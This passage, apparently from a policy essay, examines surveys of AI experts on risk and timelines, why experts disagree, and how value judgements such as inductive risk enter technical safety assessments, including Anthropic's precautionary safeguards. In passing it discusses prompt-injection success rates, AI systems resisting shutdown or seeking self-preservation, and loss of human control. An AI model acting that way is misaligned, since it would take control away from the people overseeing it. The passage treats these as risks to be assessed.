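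LEAP avoids this problem by surveying the same people again. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. This small rise can only have come from people changing their minds.

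### How wording changes the answer

Journalists could describe every answer in this table as "the risk from AI, according to experts".

| Question | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050? | LEAP experts | 62% chance |
| Will an AI-related catastrophe kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2050, if AI progress is slow? | LEAP experts | 1% chance |
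| The same, if AI progress is rapid? | LEAP experts | 5% chance |
| Will AI cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | AI Impacts respondents in 2023 | 5% chance |
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | O’Donovan and colleagues' respondents | 3% named existential risk |

The LEAP answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the AI Impacts figure are all medians. The two figures of 5 per cent cover different events, so they do not show that the surveys agree. AI permanently taking control from people without killing anyone would count only under the AI Impacts question, while a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest in charge would count only under LEAP's.

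O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts question treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and they present their own 3 per cent figure as a corrective. However, the two results are compatible. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that roughly 40 per cent of AI Impacts respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. A researcher could hold that view and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. No worry dominated the answers to the open question. The most common, malicious use, came up in 10.6 per cent of answers, and a separate category for keeping AI aligned with human values and under control accounted for another 4 per cent.

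Even closely related questions can produce very different dates. The 2047 median in the 2023 survey was for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts asked other respondents the same question about every occupation, and their median was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. A minister who saw only one of them would plan very differently depending on which it was.

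People will also agree with statements that seem to conflict. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They may think the risks are real but exaggerated. A campaigner could still accurately quote the first figure, and a company the second.

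Surveyors can misread their own questions too. Murphy and colleagues asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 per cent, which they first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that 23 per cent of colleagues would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23 per cent chance that everybody would. After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording.

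Information printed beside a question can also pull answers towards it. Before forecasting what share of American work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, panelists were told that the current figure was 2 per cent. Their median forecast was 18 per cent. A later version of the same source put the starting figure at about 4 per cent, and panelists might well have given higher forecasts if they had seen that.

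Analysts make further choices after the answers come in. AI Impacts asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that combining these into one curve for the whole group takes several judgements. Even a simple summary requires choosing which average to use. If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 90 per cent, their median is 5 per cent and their mean is 21 per cent. The median would be the same if the highest answer were 20 per cent, while the 90 per cent answer makes the mean about four times the median. Analysts would do better to print all five answers.

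### Why experts disagree

Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the spread in LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. The split was 51 to 49 per cent, so about half of the spread would remain even if every expert on the panel held the same view.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, to find out what lies behind the disagreement. About a tenth replied, and their beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted more caution. A person's answer to one of these questions predicted their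 other answers fairly well, which suggests that many experts start from a general picture of what AI is.

Only 21 per cent of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would seek some of the same means of achieving it, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the concept were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

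Learning the concept may make some people less likely to call the risks overstated, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the concept and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers (0.23 squared). The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about how it might go wrong.

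### Whether argument narrows the gap

If unfamiliarity were the main cause, reading the arguments should change people's minds. Field tested this by giving each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI that pursues the wrong goals. The fourth, for comparison, was an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the magazine article.

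Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, and they were split among four texts. Each text therefore had about 22 readers, so Field could have missed a modest effect. Also, few people give up a settled view of their own subject after five minutes' reading.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a much longer exchange, in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI discussed their disagreements. Neither side moved far towards the other. At the end, the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants, all of them specialists, put it at 20 per cent.

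The exchange did show more clearly where they differed. The participants looked for events in the next few years that might bring the two sides together, and expected one of the best candidates to close only about a twentieth of the gap. They were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of AI doing humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, and the concerned group 40 per cent. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon such harm could come and whether people would have time to prevent it, which is more useful for a minister to know than either group's estimate for 2100.

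Another method, called Delphi, asks experts for anonymous estimates, shows them the group's answers, and lets them revise over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a review of 13 such studies on the future of AI. Because the estimates are anonymous, nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public. But the method is meant to produce a consensus, so the first round is the best place to see how far the experts initially disagreed.

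### One question, several groups

Field asked all respondents how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

The average for any mixed panel is

$$M = \sum_g w_g m_g$$

where *w<sub>g</sub>* is the share of the panel that comes from group *g*, and *m<sub>g</sub>* is that group's average answer. Nobody has to change their mind for the result to change.

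| Who is on the panel | Average | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 3.57 | Experts say AI risk is overstated |
| Academics only | 3.27 | Experts lean towards "overstated" |
| Field's whole sample | 3.13 | Experts are almost evenly divided |
| A third from each group | 2.80 | Experts lean against "overstated" |
| Half academics, half safety researchers | 2.42 | Experts reject "overstated" |
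| Safety researchers only | 1.57 | Experts firmly reject "overstated" |

If a panel is made up only of academics and safety researchers, its average crosses the neutral point when safety researchers hold about 16 per cent of the seats (0.27 ÷ 1.70). The panel leans towards calling the risks overstated when one member in ten is a safety researcher, and the other way when one in five is.

The groups are very small. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, and most had taken part in the fellowship that also funded the survey. The averages for industry fit a group of 14. The gap of 0.3 between industry and academics could easily be due to chance. The gap of 1.7 between academics and safety researchers is probably real, though seven people, mostly from one fellowship, may not represent their whole field.

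No mix of these groups is obviously correct. Safety researchers have studied the arguments about catastrophe most closely, but few people who thought the danger negligible would have chosen the job. Academics in machine learning are a broader group and know the engineering slightly better, but 70 per cent of those in Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. An owl would not need to choose a mix, because a minister would learn more from the three averages side by side than from any combination of them.

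The choice of group matters much less on other subjects. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between their computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few of these were statistically significant. Most of their questions were about how fast AI will improve and spread, and these professions may really agree about that. But they did not treat safety researchers as a separate group, so they could not have detected a gap like the largest one in Field's data.

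The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also contains more policy specialists than a reader might guess. Of the 277 experts who answered *Wave 2* (2025), 97 worked at policy think tanks and 63 were computer scientists. If the groups had disagreed, the "median expert" view on science would have reflected the opinions of think tank staff more than those of computer scientists.

Including people outside the field can reverse a survey's headline finding. The experts on LEAP put the chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62 per cent. Superforecasters put it at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. Most surveys of experts leave out the public, as they should if the aim is to measure expertise, but "expert" can be defined broadly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* found that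 foreign policy experts agreed almost unanimously that governments are failing to keep pace with AI. These experts are good judges of governments, but their agreement is weak evidence about whether a future model could escape human control.

### Researchers inside AI companies

Researchers at the leading AI companies see new models months before anyone else and know about tests that their employers never publish. By Collins and Evans's standard of experience, they are among the best-qualified people to ask. But they draw salaries from these companies and many own shares in them, which makes it harder to meet the norm of disinterestedness.

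Their access seems to help them forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Company leaders came closest and were only slightly too optimistic. Other AI experts expected too little progress, and superforecasters expected even less. In 2025, for example, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. AI had scored 94 per cent by September 2026. In a survey at the end of 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

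A survey that left out the companies would therefore have lost some of the best information about how fast AI would progress. That does not make company leaders good judges of danger, for which there is no similar record to check. They also had a commercial reason to promise fast progress, and this time they happened to be roughly right.

Survey answers can reflect experts' financial interests. Tech Brew (2025) reported an earlier account of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, in which 25 per cent of researchers in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20 per cent of the British public. The gap is only five points, but the industry researchers were more likely to support the policy that saves companies money. Academics who study AI sided with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to get the creator's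 explicit permission.

On catastrophic risk, it is harder to say which answer would serve a commercial interest. Fear of AI might drive away customers or bring in strict laws, but it might also make the product seem powerful and lead to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Some insiders are alarmed. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high".

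As of July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Their request is more credible because a slowdown would seem to hurt their employers, although a slowdown that bound every company would hurt each of them much less than stopping alone. Like other lists of signatures, this one does not show what share of the signatories' colleagues agrees.

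Surveyors could leave these researchers out, count them separately, or ask them to disclose their interests. Leaving them out is the worst option because it discards the people who have seen the most and still doesn't leave a disinterested group. Some professors take company money, and some safety researchers depend on donors who fear AI.

It is better to count industry respondents separately, provided the category is specific enough to be useful. "Industry" in Field's survey could include an engineer with a year's experience at a firm that uses machine learning but doesn't develop it. A minister needs the views of people at the few companies that train the most capable models. If those people are less worried than academics, the reason could be their shares in the companies or what they have seen there, and a separate count would not show which.

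It would help if surveys asked people to disclose whether they own shares in an AI company, who pays for their research, and whether they have worked with unreleased models. Analysts could then compare people who have access to those models but no shares with people who have both. Either group might be so small that an employer could guess who was in it, so the surveyors would have to publish ranges and keep the details confidential. Using separate counts and disclosure together seems clearly better than using either alone.

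Job level also matters. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one stage removed. A chief executive may be one stage removed from the engineers who see a model fail. If so, an engineer's hesitant answer may be better informed than the executive's confident one, and a survey that grouped them together would hide the difference.

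### What fieldwork would add

A survey would have served the US Congress well in Weber's case. If somebody had asked a hundred gravitational-wave physicists whether they believed his claims about his metal bars, nearly all would probably have said no. Congress could have had that answer in a fortnight, without needing Collins's twenty years among physicists. When a field is small and has clear borders, and its members have reached agreement, a survey is quicker than the owls and easier to check.

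AI has none of these advantages, and the owls' methods would help most where surveys are weakest, in choosing whom to count. Caudill and colleagues list deciding who the relevant experts are as one element of a consensus judgement. Surveyors make this decision before they contact anyone, often by using whichever author list is easiest to get. Someone who had spent years around AI researchers would know, for instance, that people who test models for dangerous abilities often publish little, and would look for them elsewhere.

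Owls would also give some answers more weight than others. In a survey, a researcher who has spent ten years on the control of AI counts the same as one who has never thought about it. Owls would find out whose work other specialists rely on and whose they have stopped reading. Such weighting is valuable, but it is risky in AI, where standing may come from fame or from access to a company's computers. If the owls got it wrong, nobody could rerun their judgement the way another team can rerun a survey from the same list.

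Explaining why experts disagree is harder still. LEAP's panelists wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts, which gives LEAP a great advantage over a survey that collects only numbers. But the explanations averaged 92 words each, and a reader can't get clarification from the text alone. An owl who heard a sceptic say that monitoring would catch a dangerous model could ask what would happen if the monitoring failed, then take the answer to someone on the other side.

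The two methods would work best together. The owls could name the groups in advance, publish the list of people they planned to survey, and report each group's results separately. They could then interview some people who answered and, more importantly, some who did not. If 50 researchers who had ignored the email were divided in much the same way as those who replied, a minister could put far more trust in a survey with a response rate of 7 per cent.

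## Value judgements inside technical assessments of AI risk

Two AI experts can read the same test results, agree on how likely a model is to be dangerous, and still disagree when a minister asks whether it is safe. One may think a mistake would do more harm than the other does. Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Many think it brings value judgements into technical work, where Collins and Evans want scientific norms to apply.

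### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
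5. So scientists make ethical value judgements as part of their job.

A manufacturer should be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how certain the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

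Rudner thought other arguments for values in science were too weak. These arguments rest on scientists' choice of topics and their biases, but a defender of value-free science can reply that the choice comes before the research and that bias is a failing. Rudner's argument applies even when a scientist does everything well. A researcher who uses the common 5 per cent level of statistical significance accepts that, when there is no real effect, about one test in twenty will seem to find one, and neither logic nor mathematics requires that rate rather than one in a hundred.

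In *Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas adds that scientists share everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent, because other people act on what they say. Weaker evidence may be enough for a new treatment if the disease is deadly and incurable than if it is mild and already treatable. High-energy physicists can demand very strong evidence because waiting for it harms hardly anyone.

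*Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Douglas's 2009 book of the same name, explains her distinction between direct and indirect roles for values. A value has a direct role when it is itself a reason for a decision, and an indirect role when it helps decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. When scientists judge what the evidence shows, Douglas allows values only the indirect role. A researcher may demand more evidence of a model's safety because the model could kill people, but she may not conclude that it is dangerous because she dislikes the company that built it.

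### How sure is sure enough

Suppose *p* is the probability that a model is safe. Let *L* be the cost of accepting "this model is safe" when it is false, and *G* the cost of rejecting it when it is true. Accepting the claim then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pG*. Accepting is better when

$$(1-p)L < pG, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

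This follows from the general rule for rational choice that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey used in his 1956 reply to Rudner. Suppose two officials both think the model is 95 per cent likely to be safe. The first thinks releasing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, and the second thinks it would be 99 times as bad. The losses below are multiples of *G*.

| | First official | Second official |
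|---|---|---|
| *L*/*G* | 9 | 99 |
| Probability needed | Above 90% | Above 99% |
| Expected cost of accepting | 0.45 | 4.95 |
| Expected cost of rejecting | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Decision at 95% | Accept | Reject |

Neither official has misread the evidence. They would make the same decision only if more testing raised the probability above 99 per cent or lowered it below 90. Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* gives a medical case with the same figure, in which a researcher accepts a hypothesis at 95 per cent but would probably want a higher probability if all the patients were children.

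The formula is simpler than most real decisions. A government can also order more tests or allow a limited release, though waiting has drawbacks too. And if a mistake could mean extinction, *L* may be so large that the formula stops being useful. Someone who thinks wrongly calling a model safe would be a million times worse than a needless delay should want to be 99.9999 per cent sure, and no test of an AI model can provide that much certainty.

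### Reporting only probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. If a scientist declares the vaccine safe by the vet's standard, the doctor may harm a child, but if the scientist uses the doctor's standard, the vet may throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is free of live virus, the doctor and the vet can each make the right choice.

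A panel on AI is in the same position as Jeffrey's scientist. One buyer may want a model to draft letters under supervision, while another may want to offer it as a free download that anyone can alter. If the panel just calls the model "safe", it decides for both of them without knowing what either would lose if it were wrong.

Rudner had foreseen this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95 per cent, and so has made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. His view also needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives a hypothesis a probability.

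Rudner's reply is unconvincing about private belief, because people can be fairly confident of rain without first accepting a claim about how confident they are. Publishing a number is different, because an adviser has to decide when the estimate is good enough to release, and other people will act on it. If the panel had said 89 per cent instead of 95, the first official would have rejected the model. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also uses the difference between private and public decisions to complete Rudner's argument.

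Steele also considers how advisers have to report their results. Suppose a specialist puts a risk at between 60 and 70 per cent and has to report it on a scale like the climate panel's, where "likely" starts at 66 per cent. The evidence does not settle whether she should call the risk "likely". If she thinks that missing a danger would be worse than a false alarm, she will probably do so. When a scale has only five levels of confidence, a small difference in values can shift a finding by a whole level.

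### Hedging until nobody could doubt it

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that advisers can avoid making value judgements without giving probabilities. They can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, for example by saying that an outcome is possible, giving a range, or stating what follows if the reader accepts a certain rate of error. A claim hedged this way is as certain as the fact that Africa is larger than Australia, so nobody needs to weigh the consequences of its being wrong. Betz points to the climate panel's guidance, which lets authors say simply that scientists understand a process poorly. Elected politicians can then decide how much risk to take.

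Douglas had already objected that an adviser who reports uncertainty must judge that the report is accurate enough, which again depends on how bad a mistake would be. Betz replies that this is true of some statements of uncertainty but not all, because the adviser can always hedge further.

His method works well on some disputes about AI. Prompt injection means giving a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. According to the second key update to the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government published in November 2025, attackers who are allowed ten attempts succeed about half the time. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7 per cent chance. A company could therefore say that its model resists about 93 per cent of attempts, and a critic could say that attackers get through about half the time. An adviser can publish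 both figures and explain how they are related.

Most assessments involve many choices of method. Ten choices with two reasonable options each would give 1,024 versions of the result. A minister will read perhaps two pages, so somebody has to decide which versions she sees. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the resources to report every uncertainty, but says they should come as close as they can. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* answers Betz by arguing that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims.

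Hedging also makes advice less useful. It is beyond reasonable doubt that AI could escape human control and that it might not, but a minister cannot plan a budget around either statement. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, argues that scientists who hedge in this way can break a duty not to pass the buck. Sometimes a minister needs to know what specialists think, including views they are unsure about.

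Even a fully hedged statement can mislead if nobody has studied the right subject. Kurtulmus (2026), in *Science-based policymaking*, imagines a government that will close any factory that damages public health. It asks scientists about a factory that emits a certain gas. Nobody has studied the gas, so they have no harm to report, and the factory stays open. In AI, companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. A company that never looked for some other harm could truthfully say that it has found no evidence of it. Betz regards the choice of research questions as separate from the justification of findings. That is a fair defence of his theory, but a minister could still take "no evidence of harm" to mean that someone has checked.

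*Making Uncertainties Explicit* suggests that Jeffrey's approach can succeed only if choices of method add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to manipulate or misunderstand the result. It argues that climate science does not suit the approach. AI testing seems to suit it even less, since the methods are newer and both companies and campaigners are eager to quote the results. Jeffrey and Betz still give good advice on how to write a report, because a minister can question any assumption that a panel states openly.

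### When testing could not "rule out" danger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced the problem of inductive risk in 2025. According to the key update, each released new models with stronger safeguards because its own tests could not rule out that the models could help someone create biological weapons. The companies tightened security, added controls on how people could use the models, and monitored use in real time.

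The companies measured their models' performance in tests before release. Those results belong in the technical phase because another team with the same model and tests could check them, though outsiders can rarely do so in practice. The key update puts an asterisk beside every source published by an AI company, including all three for this case. It also notes research showing that evaluation reports are hard to interpret because they leave out details.

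The tests could not determine how much evidence would be enough to rule out the danger. Anthropic's policy already required stronger protections for models above a set level of capability. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy also required them for any model that the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" that level. Anthropic had decided that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections. It had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 did, but applied them anyway and said it might later remove them. The words "sufficiently far" contain a value judgement, because how far is far enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.

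The formula shows why such caution can be reasonable. The protections use some extra computing power and occasionally block a harmless question, while a missing safeguard could contribute to a great many deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving out a necessary safeguard is 999 times as bad as including an unnecessary one. The company should then leave the protections off only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that they are unnecessary. It would have to say that it "could not rule out" the danger even if it put the chance at one in 500, so a minister would be wrong to take the phrase to mean that the model was probably dangerous.

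The same evidence might not justify a different precaution. Keeping the model off the market would have cost the company and its customers far more than adding safeguards, so *G* would be higher and the required probability lower. This supports Jeffrey's view that people can't say whether evidence is strong enough until they know how it will be used.

"We could not rule it out" also closely resembles one of Betz's examples of a safely hedged statement. Yet readers learn little from it unless they know what would have counted as ruling it out. A company that demanded complete certainty could truthfully say the same of every model it built. Betz could solve this by asking the company to state its standard, such as 99 per cent confidence that the model adds less than a certain amount of danger. The key update found that companies' risk thresholds are "often implicit" and that companies lack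 clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The companies also chose the standard themselves. Anthropic wrote its policy, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that the company also changed the policy. In 2023 it promised that by the time it had a model needing this level of protection, it would have defined the next, stricter level. When it released Claude Opus 4, its published policy did not define that stricter level, and a spokesperson said that an October 2024 revision had replaced the commitment. The revision may have been sensible, since the company had learned a good deal in between. But how much risk of a biological attack the public should bear is a political matter, and the public had no vote on either version. Anthropic's caution in this decision is reassuring, but it does not show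 that other companies or later policies will be cautious.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Even a company that published an exact threshold would have to say what it was for, and the usual words for this also contain value judgements. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates something, as "cruel" does. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that "intelligence" is a thick concept when people apply it to AI, and that the benchmarks researchers use to compare models both report facts and set a standard for good performance. Several of the main terms used to discuss AI risk are thick in the same way.

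| Term | What it describes | What it evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | How often a model does certain dangerous things | Whether that is rare enough |
| Harm | A change in someone's life | Whether the change is bad, and bad enough to count |
| Loss of control | AI systems keep running although people try to stop them | Whether stopping them would cost too much |

Deciding what counts as "harm" involves a value judgement, which can settle a case before any testing starts. In another version of Kurtulmus's factory example, scientists have good evidence that the gas damages mental well-being, but they define health too narrowly to count this damage, so the factory again stays open. Under most companies' safety frameworks, a model that helped someone make a weapon would cross a threshold, while one that left many of its users lonely probably would not.

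"Loss of control" also depends partly on what people value, though it looks more factual. The International AI Safety Report counts control as lost even when people could regain it, if doing so would be extremely costly, and people with different values can disagree about what is extremely costly. Suppose hospitals and banks rely on an AI system that has stopped following instructions. Engineers could shut it down tomorrow, but a month of chaos would follow. One expert thinks the chaos would be bearable and says that people are still in control. Another thinks of the patients who would die and says that control is already lost. In a survey, the two would seem to disagree about AI, though they agree about everything that has happened and everything that could happen next.

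*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) applies inductive risk to definitions. It argues that definitions of artificial general intelligence can have large social effects, so social and political values should influence which definition people accept. This seems right for choosing a definition. A government that wants to know about loneliness should ask for a definition of harm that includes it. But once the government has chosen, a panel should not adjust the definition to reach its preferred answer.

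Banning thick terms would not help, because a minister wants to know whether a model is safe. The panel can tell her how often the model failed and under what kind of attack, and she can then decide whether to call that safe. Betz acknowledges that his defence of value-free science does not answer the criticism based on thick concepts.

### How far Collins and Evans escape the argument

Collins and Evans can accept Rudner's conclusion, since they define the technical phase by its norms and agree that it involves values. His fourth premise is harder to reconcile with their view. Rudner thinks scientists have to consider the consequences of being wrong, but Collins and Evans do not let anyone in the technical phase argue for or against a finding because of its consequences.

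Douglas's distinction removes part of this conflict. The member of the imaginary licensing panel who wanted to call fairly strong evidence weak, to protect competition, gave consequences a direct role. Douglas would forbid this, and so would Collins and Evans. A colleague who asked for more tests because a mistaken finding of "safe" could kill people would give consequences only an indirect role. Collins and Evans could allow that without abandoning any of their norms.

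But their norms do not determine how many more tests the panel should demand. A scientist can be honest, disinterested and eager to find her own mistakes without knowing whether *L* is nine or 99 times *G*. Collins and Evans could reply that ministers should set that ratio in the political phase. This would work for a few large thresholds, such as the one for biological weapons, but not for the hundreds of small decisions that testers make before they have a result. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) criticises scientists and policymakers for keeping up a "façade" of value-freedom by pretending that the consequences of error are only a political matter. Collins and Evans would be open to the same criticism if they assigned every such judgement to ministers.

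Small cautious adjustments can also combine into a larger one than anyone intended. Kurtulmus imagines a city that is considering better sea defences and wants to be moderately cautious. To be cautious, climate scientists who put the chance of damaging floods at 15 per cent report 18 per cent, and economists who put the damage at $125 million report $150 million. Each group has added a fifth, but together they raise the expected damage by 44 per cent, from about $19 million to $27 million. If five groups working on an AI model each added a fifth to their part of a risk estimate, and the parts were multiplied together, the final figure would be about two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

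Kurtulmus would make advisory bodies responsible for checking this when they combine the evidence. For AI, the simplest rule would be that everyone gives their best estimate and the panel adds any caution once, at the end, where ministers can see it. This would satisfy Collins and Evans's norm of clarity and leave most of the weighing of risks to people voters can remove.

The owls would face inductive risk too, since they have to decide when agreement is strong enough to report as a consensus. In South Africa, wrongly calling the dispute over AZT genuine would have helped to delay a drug that protected babies, while wrongly dismissing the dispute could have exposed pregnant women to a dangerous drug. The owls can reduce the problem by reporting how many specialists hold each view and their own confidence that they asked the right people.

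### Brown and Havstad on climate advice

The philosophers Brown and Havstad draw a more radical conclusion about the same difficulty in climate science. In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, they argue that climate scientists must accept or reject uncertain claims when a great deal depends on them, and that it is negligent to do so without considering the consequences of a mistake. They therefore doubt the climate panel's description of its work as "policy-neutral", a claim much like the UN AI panel's promise to be "non-prescriptive".

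Brown and Havstad also see a danger in giving advisers both authority and autonomy. A democracy restricts what the police may do because they have authority over everyone, while a private club can mostly run itself because it has no authority over anyone else. Advisers who claim to be purely scientific ask for both the public's trust and freedom from its control. That makes them an attractive target for anyone who wants to influence policy without being noticed. Brown and Havstad object less to governments negotiating over the climate panel's text than to the widespread belief that scientists alone wrote it.

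They want scientists to seek out the public's values, use them in research and state them in their papers. They call the usual division of labour, in which scientists supply facts and politicians supply values, "untenable". In their view, scientists and policymakers should investigate together, with both representing the public, and should treat each policy as a hypothesis that may turn out to be wrong.

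Brown and Havstad are right that advisers should disclose the values they use. The climate panel already publishes documents showing how its reports changed after governments intervened, and the bodies that assess AI could likewise publish their drafts. The argument about authority and autonomy applies even more strongly to AI companies, which set their own safety standards and judge whether they have met them.

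It is less clear that advisers should build the public's values into their findings. The International AI Safety Report has readers in dozens of countries, whose publics do not all fear the same mistakes. If the report called a model "safe" by one country's standard, a minister in another could not easily recover the evidence behind that judgement. Like Jeffrey's vet, she would have only someone else's verdict to go on. The report would serve her better by giving the test results and the remaining doubt, then explaining what follows if a government thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, or 99 times as bad.

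## Deciding about AI before expert opinion has settled

Ministers will often have to decide before the members of an AI panel agree, however carefully the panel separates evidence from values. Collins and Evans built their theory around the problem that politics moves faster than scientific consensus forms. On a few of the most important questions about AI, experts may not agree in time to inform decisions.

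### Questions that science cannot answer

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One was whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. A direct experiment would need about 8 billion mice to answer this with 95 per cent confidence. Another was how likely a nuclear reactor is to have a catastrophic accident. Engineers could estimate this from the failure rates of the parts, but nobody could check the estimate by running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say clearly where science ended and trans-science began.

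Many questions about AI are ordinary science, such as how often a model gives false answers in a particular test. Rare failures are more like Weinberg's mice. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests show no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in a million requests, a company would therefore need about 3 million tests without a failure. This is much easier than breeding 8 billion mice, since computers can run the tests. But the result applies only to requests like those tested, and the worst failure may come from a request no tester thought of.

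Nobody can yet test whether a model far more capable than today's would resist being switched off, because no such model exists. Researchers could test one as soon as a company built it, but the result might come too late. Estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction is similar to Weinberg's reactor problem but harder, because the engineers knew what parts a reactor had.

### Whether extinction probabilities are any use

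The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on such probabilities. In their view, a democratic state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, so it must be able to explain where its numbers came from. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic.

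Human extinction through AI is unlike anything that has happened, so the forecaster can't estimate its chance from similar past events, the way an insurer does when pricing cover for a young driver. Figures on present harm don't help much either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line drawn from deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe only current technology.

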